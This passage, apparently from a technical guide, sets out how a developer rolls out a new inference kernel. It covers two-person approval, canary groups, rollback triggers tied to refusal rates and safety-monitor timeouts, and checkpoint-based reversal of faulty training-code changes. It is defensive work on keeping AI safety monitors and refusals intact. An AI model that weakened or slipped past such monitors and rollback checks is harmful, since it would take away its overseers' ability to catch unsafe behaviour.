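The last row compares the new kernel with the fixed reference. Earlier changes had already caused a loss of 0.40 points, and the new kernel brings the total to 0.45. This is still acceptable, but the interval reaches 0.89, close to the limit of 1. Another change of the same kind could fail even if it did little harm by itself, so the developer schedules a full safety evaluation before that happens.

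Two people have to approve the release. An engineer who did not supervise the agent checks the code and confirms that the tests ran the kernel that users will get. A member of the safety team reads the 26 flips and a sample of the other answers, then decides whether the evidence about refusals is good enough. Neither can change a limit for this release. To get an exception, they have to ask a named executive, who records the reason.

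The kernel then goes to a canary group that receives 1% of requests, chosen at random. Suppose the service gets ten million requests a day and normally refuses 0.5% of them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.05 points, the canary needs about

7.85 × 0.005 × 0.995 / 0.0005² ≈ 156,000 requests.

At 100,000 requests a day, that takes a little over a day and a half, so the developer allows two days. The calculation treats requests as independent, so the trial could need to be longer if a few heavy users send many of them. The developer compares the canary with the old kernel over the same two days because requests can vary from week to week. The trial also has to include long conversations and sessions that users resume after a break; a one-hour trial, for example, could not have revealed Anthropic's caching bug.

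After two days at 1% and two more at 10%, the kernel goes to everyone. At every stage, the person on duty switches back to the old kernel if any of these conditions is met:

- On any group of servers, the average difference between the tokens chosen and those a trusted implementation would choose is higher than in any sound test run.
- A safety filter or monitor times out more often than with the old kernel, or receives no text.
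- The refusal rate falls by more than 0.05 points compared with the old kernel.
- A reviewer confirms a dangerous answer to a request that the old kernel refuses in repeated trials.

The person on duty can switch back to the old kernel without permission, but both approvers must agree to bring the new one back. Switching back is quick only if the old kernel still works with the rest of the software, so the developer keeps it installed and tests it every night for 30 days. Anthropic's routing error became common more than three weeks after it began, when engineers changed something else. If none of the conditions is met in those 30 days, the approvers close the record and store the new kernel's outputs as the reference for the next change. They leave the fixed reference unchanged until the full safety evaluation is complete.

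### Reversing a change to training code

Restoring the old training code does not remove the effects of the new code from the weights. If a developer finds a fault 3,000 steps after a change, the cleanest remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before the change and repeat those steps. The developer therefore has to keep that checkpoint, along with the optimiser's state and the position in the data, until they have finished checking the change. On a large run, it may be worth pausing briefly to test a change thoroughly, because repeating several days of training would take much longer.

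Further training with the corrected code may repair some of the damage, but the developer then has to show that it did. This is difficult when the fault affected something hard to measure, as with the reasoning that reached the reward code at Anthropic and OpenAI. The fault can also affect later models if they were trained on the faulty model's outputs. An approval record for training code should therefore list the checkpoints and datasets produced after the change, so that the developer can find everything a fault might have affected.
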